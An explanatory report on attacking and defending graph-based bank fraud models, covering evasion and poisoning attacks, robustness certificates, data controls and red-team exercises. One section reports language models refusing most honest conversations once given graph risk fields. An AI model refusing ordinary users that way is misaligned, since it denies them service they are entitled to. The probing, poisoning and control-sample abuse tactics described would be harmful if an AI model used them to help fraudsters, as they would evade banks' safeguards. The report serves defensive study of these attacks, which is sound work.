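A standard GNN passes information along edges. In most graph transformers, each node can use information from every other node directly, and the model learns how much attention to give each one. To retain information about the edges, many of these models add numbers describing a node's position, such as its distance from other nodes.

Using distances between nodes makes attacks on graph transformers harder to compute, because adding a shortcut makes a distance jump, say from 3 to 2, with no useful gradient in between. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, designed the first adaptive attacks on these models by smoothing out the jumps. For Graphormer, one of the five architectures they attacked, they treated an edge that exists with probability p as having length 1/p. An edge with probability 0.5 has length 2 and a certain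 edge has length 1, so the distance changes gradually as the probability changes.

Neither graph transformers nor ordinary GNNs are more robust in general. In one test, the models had to recognise fake news from the users who retweeted it. The attacker could add retweeters taken from other stories, so every added node had the features of a real user. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. A plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, though one transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. On artificial graphs with clusters, the transformers were more robust than the ordinary GNNs at small attack budgets.

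Adversarial training greatly improved Graphormer, which had been one of the weakest models. It ended up far more robust than a GCN trained the same way, which hardly benefited. Foth and colleagues see this as further evidence, after GPRGNN's results, that adversarial training works best on models that can learn how much weight to give information from other nodes.

None of the tests by Foth and colleagues used payments. Attention between every pair of accounts would also be impractical for a large bank, since a million accounts form a trillion ordered pairs. GAGA, the detector that resisted MonTi best, is a transformer that avoids this by first combining neighbours into groups, but Foth and colleagues didn't test it.

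### Proving that an attack can't succeed

If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for any attack within a limited budget of changes to the graph. The most common method, randomised smoothing, makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the model on each, and takes a vote.

Suppose the bank makes many copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability 0.9 in each copy, and flags an account if the model flags it in more than half of them. The model flags account A in 85% of the copies. A fraudster then adds five edges to the graph. The chance that all five are deleted from a copy is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Those copies are like copies of the original graph, so the model flags A in 85% of them. Even if the model misses A in every other copy, it flags A in at least 0.59 × 0.85 = 50.2% of all copies, and A stays flagged. With six added edges, the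 guaranteed share falls to 45.2%, which is too low to prove that A stays flagged, although the attack might still fail.

A higher deletion rate gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the model fewer links to use. The table assumes that the model flags the account in 85% of the copies at every deletion rate, which becomes harder as more links are deleted.

| Chance of deleting each edge | Added edges that can't change the decision | Average links left, for an account with 20 |
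|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 52 | 0.2 |

At a deletion rate of 0.9, an account with only two links has none at all in 81% of the copies.

The bank also has to estimate the vote from a sample. Certifying five edges requires a true share above 84.7%. If the model flags A in 85% of 100,000 copies, the bank can be 95% confident that the true share is above that threshold, but the same result from 10,000 copies would not give it that confidence. Scoring an account 100,000 times is feasible in an overnight review but not while a customer waits at a till.

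Gosch and colleagues certified their Citeseer models using 100,000 copies of the graph, in which they deleted 60% of the real edges and added each missing edge with a probability of 1%. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds.

| Model | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Certified against 3 added edges | Certified against 5 deleted edges |
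|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Soft-Median | 72.9% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

With smoothing, the GCN lost almost half its accuracy and gained hardly any guarantee, while the adversarially trained GPRGNN lost only 1.4 points. But in a graph of about 2,100 nodes, the noise added in smoothing gives each node around 21 random links and leaves it between one and two real ones. A model can hardly stay accurate with that much noise unless it relies mainly on each node's own features, so the model with the best certificate may be the one that uses the graph least.

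Three added edges is also a small budget for a fraudster, who can make three more payments in minutes.

Like ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy can mislead when fraud is rare, because a model that never flags anyone scores almost 100% against any attack. A bank should instead measure the share of frauds that the model provably still catches under attack, at a false-alarm rate its analysts can handle.

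### Certificates for new accounts and whole rings

A certificate for added edges doesn't directly cover a ring that opens new accounts. For this case, Lai developed node-aware bi-smoothing, which randomly deletes both nodes and edges. A new account can affect a vote only if the account and at least one of its links survive the deletion.

Suppose the bank deletes each account and each link with probability 0.9, and the ring gives each new account five links to existing ones. A new account then has no influence on a copy with probability

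0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.959.

If the model flags A in 85% of the copies, twelve such accounts can't change the decision, because 0.959¹² × 0.85 = 0.51. The ring would need at least thirteen accounts to have any chance, which would cost $273 at the $21 per account that Tan and colleagues reported. However, each of A's genuine neighbours appears in at most 1% of the copies, so the model would have to flag A based almost entirely on A's own behaviour.

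A certificate for one account also assumes that the attacker uses his whole budget on it. Lai's collective certificate covers many accounts at once, with the attacker's budget shared among them. Suppose 100 flagged accounts can each withstand two added edges but not three, and a ring can add 15. Separate certificates would not guarantee that any of the accounts stays flagged. But if each edge affects only one account, the ring needs three edges to change each decision, so it can change at most five, and at least 95 accounts stay flagged.

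In a real GNN, one edge can affect several accounts, so finding the attacker's best plan becomes a large optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices. Lai relaxes it to a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The relaxation allows fractional choices that a real attacker can't make, so the guarantee still holds but may understate the model's robustness.

Certificates against poisoning are harder to obtain because the bank has to account for how each change would affect training. With randomised smoothing, it would have to train a separate model on each random copy of the training graph.

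All these proofs for added edges and accounts assume that A's own features stay the same. In a bank's data, each new payment changes them too. If the bank calculates those features from the full payment history before it deletes any edges, the attacker's payments influence every copy, and the certificate doesn't apply. The bank would have to delete payments first and recalculate the features for each copy.

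## How can the training data and the running system be protected?

Even a robust model makes mistakes if a bank trains it on false labels, and a fraudster with unlimited attempts can find its weaknesses. Banks therefore also need controls on the training data and on the system around the model.

In the earlier poisoning example, the fraud ring's five undisputed payments lowered the fraud rate in one leaf of a decision tree from 0.60 to 0.48, so the retrained tree stopped flagging that pattern. The table lists the controls that could apply to one of those payments between its arrival and the release of a model trained on it. "Practice" marks controls that institutions use or experts recommend, without a measured effect on an attacker.

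| Control | Attack it addresses | Attack it leaves open | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on attempts, vague decline reasons | Probing | Probing through many unlinked accounts | Practice, plus simulated attacks |
| Separate rules, models and reviewers | Evasion of one model | Payments that look ordinary to every layer | Practice |
| Monitoring of the graph | Large injection attacks | A few well-chosen links | Practice |
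| Control sample | None directly; it corrects bias from the model's own decisions | Undisputed fraud with a low score | Practice at Stripe |
| Records of each label's origin | Relabelling by insiders, tampered feeds | Fraud nobody reports | Practice |
| Waiting period | Fraud reported late | Fraud nobody reports | Delays measured on real payments |
| Limits per linked group | Many examples from one ring | Rings with no visible links | Proofs and tests on public graphs, for a related method |
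| Outlier and influence checks | Conspicuous poisoning | Poisoning that looks ordinary | Tests with mixed results |
| Trusted set and release checks | Lost recall on known patterns | New patterns, backdoors | Practice |
| Rollback and data removal | Damage found after release | Poisoning nobody identifies | Tests on public datasets |

Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences for financial AI on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions.

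### While the bank decides on the payment

The ring may have probed the bank's controls before it sent the payment. If the bank declines every payment above a secret limit between 0 and 1,000 euros, someone who halves the range with each attempt will find the limit to within 8 euros in seven attempts. Allowing only three attempts a day would delay them until the third day.

Limits on attempts work better when the decision depends on many features. The attacker in the FRAUD-RLA simulation, for example, needed hundreds of attempts to learn much about a random forest. A per-card limit would hardly affect him if he changed cards after every decline, but a limit on failures across all the cards used on one device could stop him early, unless he also changed devices.

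Vague or delayed decline reasons also make probing harder, but they leave honest customers unable to correct a mistake. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments.

Some of these customers may have a legal right to know more. Under EU data protection law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit check that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in understandable terms, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

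A bank could tell a customer that it declined his payment because the recipient was new and the amount unusually large for him, without disclosing the cut-off values. It could also verify his identity first, so that a thief with a stolen card doesn't get the explanation. But a fraudster who uses his own account would pass that check. In money-laundering cases, banks are generally not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported him.

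If the ring's payment gets past the main model, a separate rule might still stop it. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues, who worked at Booking.com, describe how investigators at online businesses write rules to cover a new attack until the model learns to recognise it, though these rules can quickly become ineffective. Deleting an old rule still carries a risk, because fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether they still fail.

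A second layer helps most if it fails on different payments than the first. Suppose the model misses 20% of frauds and the rules miss 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of frauds get past both. If both rely heavily on account age, a fraudster who buys an old account may evade both.

False labels can't corrupt a layer that uses no labels. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes one that looks for shared structure among accounts and can produce results on the day of an attack. The paper doesn't compare it with a GNN on the same incidents, so it doesn't measure how much such a layer would add to a GNN.

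People can examine only a small share of payments. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payment company Ant International intervenes in 0.5% of payments, or 5,000 in a million. If the company enforced that share strictly, a fraud ring could send thousands of crude decoys to use up the quota and push its real frauds below the cut-off.

Monitoring can reveal changes that are not visible in any single payment, such as a sudden rise in links between new accounts and old ones. MonTi's attacks on the news graph added over two thousand links on average, which should be visible when monitoring that neighbourhood. An attack of that size would barely change the totals for a large bank's whole graph. The five payments that hid account A in the toy model would be hard to notice even locally.

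Monitors also raise false alarms. Tax and colleagues observe that changes to a company's own website tend to shift the data suddenly, while fraudsters tend to adapt gradually. An alarm for sudden jumps may therefore mostly detect the company's software updates. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out another weakness in alarms based on the model's error rate, which use only payments whose labels have arrived.

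### Letting some risky payments through

If the model had blocked the ring's payment, the bank might never have found out whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an older talk about Stripe, Manapat describes a model that was retrained a year after the first with the same features and algorithm. It performed much worse, mainly because the outcomes of blocked payments were missing.

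The remedy is a control sample, in which the bank lets through a small random share of the payments it would normally block. In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block 100,000 of them. The company lets through 5% of those 100,000, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through normally. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. When the company retrains the model, it gives each payment in the control sample a weight of 20.

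This calculation includes only the low-scoring frauds that somebody reports. If another 10,000 went undisputed, as the ring's payments did, the true recall would be 80%. The bank also has to investigate a random sample of accepted payments to find undisputed frauds.

The sample's 4,000 frauds would cost 400,000 euros at 100 euros each. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for such losses and spending most of it on payments near the decision threshold, where the model is least certain. A payment just over the threshold might have a good chance of going through, and one with the highest score a chance of one in a thousand or less.

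Fraudsters can also abuse a control sample. If the bank makes a new random choice for each attempt, a fraudster who repeats a blocked payment 14 times has a 51% chance of getting it through at least once. The bank can prevent this by making one choice per card or linked group, and it can limit the loss by excluding large payments.

Second, the weights make poisoning easier. Suppose a fraud that nobody disputed enters the leaf through the control sample, labeled as honest and with a weight of 20. The leaf's fraud rate falls from 0.60 to 12 out of 40, or 0.30, a bigger drop than five ordinary payments caused. So a bank should investigate every payment in the sample instead of treating the absence of a complaint as proof that the payment was honest.

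Tax and colleagues call control groups a common solution in e-commerce but stress their high cost. Without a control group, a test covers only part of the traffic. *SR-Fraud* (2026), for example, tests fraud detectors on 16,140 real payments that earlier checks had allowed, and limits its conclusions to those payments. Similarly, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that a model may never learn correctly if an insurer investigates only the most suspicious claims. One alternative it considers is to pick claims at random, giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection.

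### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a bank wants to be 95% sure that less than 1% of the payments it approves automatically are fraudulent. It audits n of them at random and finds no fraud. It then needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which requires 299 audits.

The fraud rate may have changed, however, by the time the audit results arrive. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, allows for this. If the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month and the audits are four months old on average, they have to show a rate below 0.6%, which requires 498 audits without a fraud. Deng's full method needs more because it tests several thresholds repeatedly. Deng also proves that past audits can't establish a limit on the current fraud rate without an assumption about how fast it changes, and an attacker who adapts quickly can break that assumption.

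Deng simulated such audits on three public datasets, with the allowance set to zero. The system could automate 67% to 84% of decisions, but reviewers had to look at 24% to 46% of all cases, including the audits. A bank that handles millions of payments a day could not review a quarter of them.

### From outcome to label

A fraud ring's payment can go through without anyone complaining, so the bank should label an undisputed payment "no dispute so far" rather than give it the same label as a payment that an analyst has investigated and cleared. A useful record also includes who or what supplied the label, when, on what evidence, and any later changes. If a supplier's feed turns out to be corrupt, the bank can then find every example that came from it.

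The NIST (2025) taxonomy recommends provenance records and access controls against targeted poisoning, which it describes as notoriously hard to defend against. Provenance records would help expose an insider who relabelled three frauds. They wouldn't correct the label on the ring's payment, because no one tampered with that label.

A waiting period gives victims time to report fraud before the bank uses a payment as an honest example in training. Han and colleagues measured these reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026, using the reports that had arrived by 26 October. The last column applies their percentages to 1,000 frauds.

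| Wait | Share of reported frauds already known | Frauds still labelled honest, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 65.5% | 345 |
| 60 days | 85.7% | 143 |
| 90 days | 93.9% | 61 |
| 120 days | 98.3% | 17 |

Manapat described a 60-day wait at Stripe. With Ant International's delays, a wait of that length would leave one in seven of these frauds mislabelled. Waiting 120 days would correct most of them, but the model would then learn nothing from the latest four months of legitimate payments. The real error is also larger than the table's percentages, which leave out frauds not reported by October.

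A bank can try to correct for late reports without waiting for them. If 65.5% of frauds are normally reported within 30 days, and 131 of last month's frauds were reported in that time, the bank can estimate a total of about 200. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that this method fails if reporting habits change. If only half of the 200 frauds were reported within 30 days, the bank would count 100 and estimate a total of 153.

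For some kinds of fraud, no practical waiting period is long enough to make labels reliable. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) finds delays of up to 16 years in detecting corporate fraud. Its test data includes "not fraud" labels only if they are at least eight years old.

### Limiting what one ring can teach the model

If the ring's five payments came from accounts that share a device, the bank could count them as one example. The leaf would then hold 12 frauds among 21 payments, a rate of 0.57, and the bank would still flag the pattern. A limit like this is also useful against attacks that rely on volume. NIST describes several efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

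The limit fails if the ring uses a separate device for each account. It can also remove useful evidence, even without an attack. If the 12 confirmed frauds in the leaf came from two rings and the bank counted each ring once, the leaf would hold 2 frauds among 10 payments. Applying the limit only to honest examples avoids this, but then a group of false disputes against one shop would still have its full effect.

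The splitting method mentioned earlier trains models on separate parts of the data and has them vote. Each false label affects only one model, so the method can guarantee a limit on the damage that a given number of false labels can do. If 40 of 50 models vote to flag an account and ties count as fraud, 15 false labels cannot change the decision. The bank could also keep each linked group in one part, so that all of a ring's labels together would affect only one vote.

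Gosch and colleagues tested this method with scarce labels. Dividing the labels of the Cora-ML citation graph among 80 models reduced accuracy from 79% to about 40%, and dividing the links among more than 50 models left almost no connections in each part. One of Ant International's training sets contained 732 frauds, so 80 models would get about nine each. Gosch and colleagues improved the results by adding predicted labels and links to each part, but they tested this on general benchmarks, not fraud data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a similar vote that also covers changes to nodes and their features.

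### Finding suspicious training examples

Data cleaning often starts by removing outliers, records that look unlike most others. In fraud data, this can delete the examples most needed to train a model. Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and ten of those are a new kind of fraud with very unusual features. Removing the most unusual 1% deletes 1,000 payments, probably including all ten. A fraud ring's payments may well stay, because fraud that nobody disputes often looks ordinary. In Paladini and colleagues' bank simulation, removing outliers did not consistently improve results. Sending outliers to an investigator instead keeps the rare frauds in the data but takes more work.

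An influence check instead measures how each example changes the model. One method that NIST describes adds examples one at a time and rejects any that reduce accuracy. It can miss an attack in which each example has only a small effect. Adding one of the ring's payments to the leaf lowers the fraud rate only to 0.57, which changes no decisions. The bank would have to test all five payments together, for instance by leaving out each linked group in turn and checking which decisions change.

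With a large network, retraining for every group would take too long, so banks would need an approximation such as influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect without retraining. NIST warns that data cleaning works better when an attacker controls a large part of the data than when the attack is stealthy. It also cites a proof that there are fundamental limits to defences against subpopulation poisoning, which targets cases with shared features.

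### Comparing the new model with the old

Both influence checks and release tests need some labels that the attacker couldn't have affected. A bank can keep a small trusted set whose labels investigators have checked, and restrict who can see or change it. A random sample alone would contain too few frauds. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, 10,000 random payments contain about ten frauds. The set also needs confirmed examples of every known fraud pattern, and the bank has to reweight the results before using them to estimate precision.

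If a bank had a model that needed few labels, it could also train on some of the trusted examples and keep others for testing. Han and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled payment histories, then fine-tuned it on 76 frauds and a sample of honest payments. At an intervention rate of 0.5%, it caught 28% of fraud, compared with 10% for the same architecture trained only on the full labelled set, which contained 732 frauds. However, their labels had no special checks, and an attacker might still poison the unlabelled histories.

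Before releasing a new model, the bank scores the trusted set with both the old model and the new one. Suppose the set has 1,000 frauds, of which the old model catches 800 and the new one 810. Among the 20 frauds that share the ring's pattern, however, the number caught falls from 16 to 12. The bank would miss this drop if it looked only at the total, so it also compares results for each pattern and customer segment.

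With only 20 cases, the loss could be due to chance. If the new model misses five frauds that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed, two equally good models would produce a split at least that bad 11% of the time. A bank that tracks 50 patterns might see several such drops in every release. Holding back every release until someone has examined the drops would be safe but slow, and the old model would keep missing new fraud in the meantime.

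Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss slow poisoning. If recall on a pattern falls by 2% of its value at each of 12 releases, it ends more than a fifth lower, although no single drop looks serious. A fixed minimum recall for each pattern prevents this. Even with this minimum, a release check will rarely find a backdoor.

### Undoing the damage

If the bank discovers the ring after releasing the new model, it can go back to the old one, provided it kept that model and the code that calculates its features. This restores the old recall on the ring's pattern, but the bank loses whatever the new model had learned about other fraud. To fix the problem permanently, the bank has to remove the effect of the false examples.

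Removing only the examples the bank has found may not be enough. If the ring had planted ten payments in the leaf and the bank deleted five, the fraud rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.48, still below the threshold. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found the same problem in experiments where an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data. Even when the defender had found 80% of the manipulated examples, retraining without those examples failed to remove the harm. One alternative removed a backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the manipulated examples, but it failed completely against another kind of manipulation.

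In a graph, the effects of a bad example can also spread to its neighbours through message passing. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods for removing these effects from GNNs failed even when the defender knew every manipulated item. The paper's own method, Cognac, recovered most of the performance of a model trained on fully corrected data when the defender had identified only 5% of the manipulated items. To find even that 5%, a bank would have to trace a missed fraud back to the training examples responsible. NIST calls this process poison forensics, and it is much easier with a record of where each label came from.

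## How do internal red teams test a risk model?

Institutions use most of the controls in the previous section without published evidence of how well they work against an attacker. An institution can gather some of that evidence with a red team, a group of staff or contractors it authorises to attack its own system and find weaknesses.

### How a red team differs from other testers

Banks already test their models in other ways. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as an assessment of whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. One part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what really happened, so it will miss a successful attack that nobody reported.

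A penetration tester looks for ways into computer systems, such as a stolen password that would let an outsider read the model's parameters. A fraud ring that opens accounts and sends payments doesn't need to break in. Someone testing a fraud rule checks that it works as intended, for instance that every payment above 3,000 euros to a new recipient raises an alert. The rule can pass this test even if a ring could avoid the alert by sending 2,900 euros twice.

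A red team starts with an attacker's goal, such as getting 5,000 euros out of an account the attacker controls, and tries any route it is authorised to use. This work can overlap with validation. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and have enough independence and standing to get it changed. A bank could reasonably treat red-team results as part of that challenge.

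### Setting up an exercise

Suppose a payment company uses a GNN to score transfers and blocks those that score above a threshold. The figures in this example are invented, and the steps follow from the research in earlier sections rather than from any institution's published procedure.

The executive responsible for the model first signs a written authorisation that names the testers, the dates, the systems and data they may use, and the people who can stop the test. The legal and data-protection teams must also agree, because the graph contains customers' payments. The company should protect the details of the attacks as carefully as the model's parameters, since a working attack would be valuable to a fraud ring.

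The testers then write down who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. In this example, the attacker is a ring that wants to move 5,000 euros per fraud. It can open new accounts for 20 euros each and send payments from accounts it controls, but it can't delete payments or alter anyone else's. It can spend up to 200 euros on disguising each fraud. An attack succeeds if the 5,000 euros leaves the ring's last account without being blocked. The testers set these rules before the first attack so that they can't loosen them after a run of failures. The NIST taxonomy provides standard terms for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

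Red teams work on a copy of the graph and model that has no connection to live payments. The copy needs the company's alert rules, limits on attempts and feature code as well as the GNN. When a tester adds a payment, the feature code recalculates every feature the payment affects. Before attacking, the testers score several thousand old payments on the copy and check that the results match the live system's.

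A copy can't show how people would react. The testers can include the company's reviewers by mixing alerts from the copy with old cases in a separate queue, without telling the reviewers which are which. They still have to assume how many victims would complain.

### Attacking with more and more knowledge

The testers first run 200 scripted frauds without disguise. The system stops 160 of them and misses 40. The testers then try to disguise the 160 it stopped, once at each of three levels of knowledge.

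| What the testers know | Extra frauds hidden, out of 160 | Fraud value missed, out of €1,000,000 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | €200,000 | – |
| Up to 20 accept-or-decline answers per fraud | 8 | €240,000 | €1,200 |
| The list of features, plus a surrogate model | 24 | €320,000 | €600 |
| The parameters, thresholds and defences | 64 | €520,000 | €300 |

The total value of the missed frauds is a better measure than the number of successes when frauds differ in size. The cost per success includes what the ring spent on failed attempts. At the first level, the ring spent an average of 60 euros on each of 160 frauds, or 9,600 euros, and hid eight of them, so each success cost 1,200 euros. This figure excludes the cost of the testers' time and of building the surrogate, which a real ring could spread over many frauds.

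The comparison helps the company decide what to keep secret. In this example, an attacker with the feature list and a surrogate model hides three times as many frauds as one who can only probe, so the company might worry about a former analyst who remembers the features. But the attack is profitable even for the least informed attacker, who spends 1,200 euros to save 5,000.

The company can't skip tests that give the attacker less knowledge, because such attackers sometimes do better. The ring attack MonTi, for example, did better against two detectors when it used a plain surrogate model.

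An average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out the frauds that monitoring missed. Suppose the company's monitoring finds 16 of the 64 frauds hidden at the highest level within 90 days, taking five days on average. It would be better to report that monitoring found a quarter of the hidden frauds within 90 days and missed the rest than to report only the five-day average.

### Replaying the retraining

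To test poisoning, the testers restore the training data as it stood on 1 March and replay the next six months. Each month, they add the ring's payments, score them with the current model, apply the company's labelling rules and waiting period, and retrain the model. As a result, some of the ring's frauds enter the training data labelled as honest.

They then repeat the replay with correct labels on the same payments. Both replays use several random starts because results vary a little between training runs. Suppose the final models face 200 new frauds of the ring's type. Over five runs, the models trained on correct labels catch between 158 and 166 of them, and those trained on the false labels catch between 131 and 139. The false labels therefore cause the models to miss about 27 more frauds. If the two ranges had overlapped heavily, the testers could not have attributed the difference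 to the labels with much confidence.

The replay should include the checks the company runs before it releases a model. If those checks would have stopped the poisoned model in April, the ring would never have benefited from the later months.

### Repair and retest

The defenders need enough detail to reproduce each successful attack, including the payments, the scores before and after, and the links or features that changed the score. The testers withhold some attacks because defenders who had every example could train the model to recognise those examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

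Suppose most of the successful attacks used small payments to long-established shops. The defenders reduce the influence of any link less than 30 days old and retrain the model. The testers replay the 64 attacks that worked at the highest level, and only 6 still succeed. They then search for new attacks with full knowledge of the repair, and hide 45 of the original 160 frauds. The repair therefore reduced successful attacks by about 30% against an attacker who adapts, compared with 91% in the replay.

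The repair may also affect honest customers. If the company handles a million honest payments a day and the share that raises a false alarm goes from 0.5% to 0.6%, its analysts get 1,000 more false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 167 hours, a day's work for about 21 people. The company could raise the alert threshold to restore the old number of alarms, but then it has to measure missed fraud again at the new threshold, with and without an attack.

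### What does a clean result show?

Suppose 100 attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of this would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048,

or slightly less than 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. As with the audits in the previous section, a limit of 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

A 3% limit on the attack success rate may not be reassuring. A ring that makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

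The calculation also assumes that the 100 attacks are independent. If the testers made ten slightly different versions of each of ten frauds, and all versions of a fraud tend to fail together, the 100 attacks may provide little more information than ten would. Ten attempts without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. The testers would learn more by trying 100 different frauds once each.

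The limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers sampled, in the proportions they sampled them. A hundred failed attempts to reroute payments provide no information about a ring that opens new accounts. Fraudsters have no reason to choose attacks at random, since they will repeat whatever works. The limit also applies only to the model that was tested, so it may not hold after the company retrains it.

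### Attacks that take several rounds

A fraudster who is refused can try a different approach, so a test with a single attempt can miss some of the risk. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that read a conversation and decide whether to reject the request, ask a question or comply. The conversations came from Fraud-R1, a collection in which a fraudster builds trust over several messages before asking for money or passwords.

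Some of the models also received graph information. The researchers built a small graph for each conversation, with nodes for things such as the sender, the organisation they claim to represent, and any phone numbers or web links. A GNN estimated the risk in each round, and the language model received that score and several other fields as text. A "temporal" version included changes over time, which a "static" version left out.

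The main measure rewards early refusal. It is the average, over four rounds, of the share of frauds refused by the end of each round:

score = ¼ × (share refused by round 1 + by round 2 + by round 3 + by round 4).

A fraud counts as 1 if the model refuses it immediately, 0.5 if the model refuses it in the third round, and 0 if the model never refuses it. The scripted attack used fraudster messages fixed in advance, while in the adaptive attack a program rewrote each later message in response to the model's last decision.

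| Information given to the model | Score, scripted attack | Score, adaptive attack | Frauds refused in round 1 | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.847 | 0.838 | 77.5% | 36% |
| Plus static graph | 0.950 | 0.944 | 92.5% | 89% |
| Plus temporal graph | 0.978 | 0.963 | 95.0% | 84% |

Graph information helped the models refuse fraud earlier, but with it they also refused most honest people. If 9,900 of 10,000 conversations were honest, the model with the temporal graph would refuse about 8,300 of the honest ones, and the model without a graph would refuse about 3,600. Neither model would be usable as it stands.

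Jiang and colleagues' own single-round tests revealed this trade-off, although they argue that such tests hide it. The share of honest messages refused rose from 46% without a graph to 81% with the static graph and 79% with the temporal one. Testing on honest messages revealed the problem, regardless of the number of rounds.

The adaptive attack had little opportunity to adapt, because its first message was the same as in the scripted attack and a refusal ended the conversation. With the temporal graph, the models refused 76 of the 80 frauds in the first round, so the attacker could respond in at most four. The small difference between the scripted and adaptive scores therefore doesn't show that the models can withstand a persistent fraudster. Real fraudsters can also start a new conversation after a refusal.

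The 80 results come from two models, each tested on two sets of 20 conversations, so they cover at most 40 different conversations and are not fully independent either. Both models were small (Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4-mini), and larger ones might use the graph better.

The GNN doesn't seem to have caused the false refusals. In a check on one data split, its temporal version gave fraudulent conversations an average risk of 0.80 and honest ones 0.07. In a larger test, Qwen still refused about 88% of the honest conversations when given their low scores. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these with scores from fraud cases, it refused about 98%. They conclude that Qwen reacts mostly to the presence of graph fields and much less to the score. But the other fields stayed the same throughout, so their contents could also have led Qwen to refuse. A tester could check this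 by sending the same fields empty.

In one set of tests, telling the model not to reject routine messages without direct evidence of fraud reduced false refusals with the temporal graph from 85% to 70%. Jiang and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, showing the model the graph fields only when the GNN's score is above a threshold. A red team would need to attack that arrangement separately, because a fraudster who kept his GNN score low would face the model without the graph fields, which is weaker.

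The study also shows why a red team has to decide in advance what counts as a refusal. Some replies from the version without a graph started with "REJECT" but didn't properly identify the fraud. When another language model judged that version's full replies, the estimated success rate fell by up to 30 percentage points on some splits.

### Who tests models this way?

Banks and payment companies publish very little about red-team exercises on their fraud models. One of the few public accounts comes from HiddenLayer (2024), a company that sells security for AI systems. It describes an exercise for an unnamed financial firm with more than 50 million users and over 5 billion transactions a year.

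HiddenLayer's team looked for features that an attacker could influence, then changed as few of them as possible to turn a "fraudulent" verdict into a "legitimate" one. The team gave the client a prioritized list of weaknesses. The case study doesn't report how many attacks succeeded, what they would have cost a fraudster, or whether anyone retested the models after fixing them. The attack that changes the fewest features isn't necessarily the cheapest. The case study is also partly an advertisement, since it recommends HiddenLayer's own monitoring product as part of the solution.

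Technology companies have been more open. In 2021, Microsoft reported that its AI red team routinely used an automated tool called Counterfit to attack the company's production AI services and was trying the tool on models still in development. Microsoft didn't name the services or publish success rates. MITRE also lists the exercises described earlier, in which Kaspersky attacked its own malware detector and iProov's red team attacked face checks.

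Microsoft also surveyed 28 organisations at the time, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. The survey is now five years old and covered governments and non-profits as well as businesses, so it is weak evidence about banks today.

Much of the other published material is advice. *Financial services under threat by adversarial AI*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, recommends a permanent red team that includes security testers, data scientists and governance specialists. The survey by Zeng and colleagues calls for stress tests that cover a financial model's whole life cycle, and for benchmarks suited to finance. Neither source is evidence that institutions already work this way.

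### What can the available tools attack?

Counterfit gives security staff one set of commands for running published attacks. Microsoft's *Counterfit* page lists version 1.1.0, with attacks for text, images and tables but none for graphs. One of its practice targets is a credit-fraud model, which the example on the page attacks with HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final decisions. It starts from an input that the model accepts and moves it towards the fraudulent one, making sure the model still accepts it.

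Counterfit also seems to be ageing. In March 2025, the open-source project tracker Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to its code as October 2023. Microsoft (2024) still considered Counterfit useful for traditional machine learning, but built a separate tool, PyRIT, for generative AI because the threats were so different.

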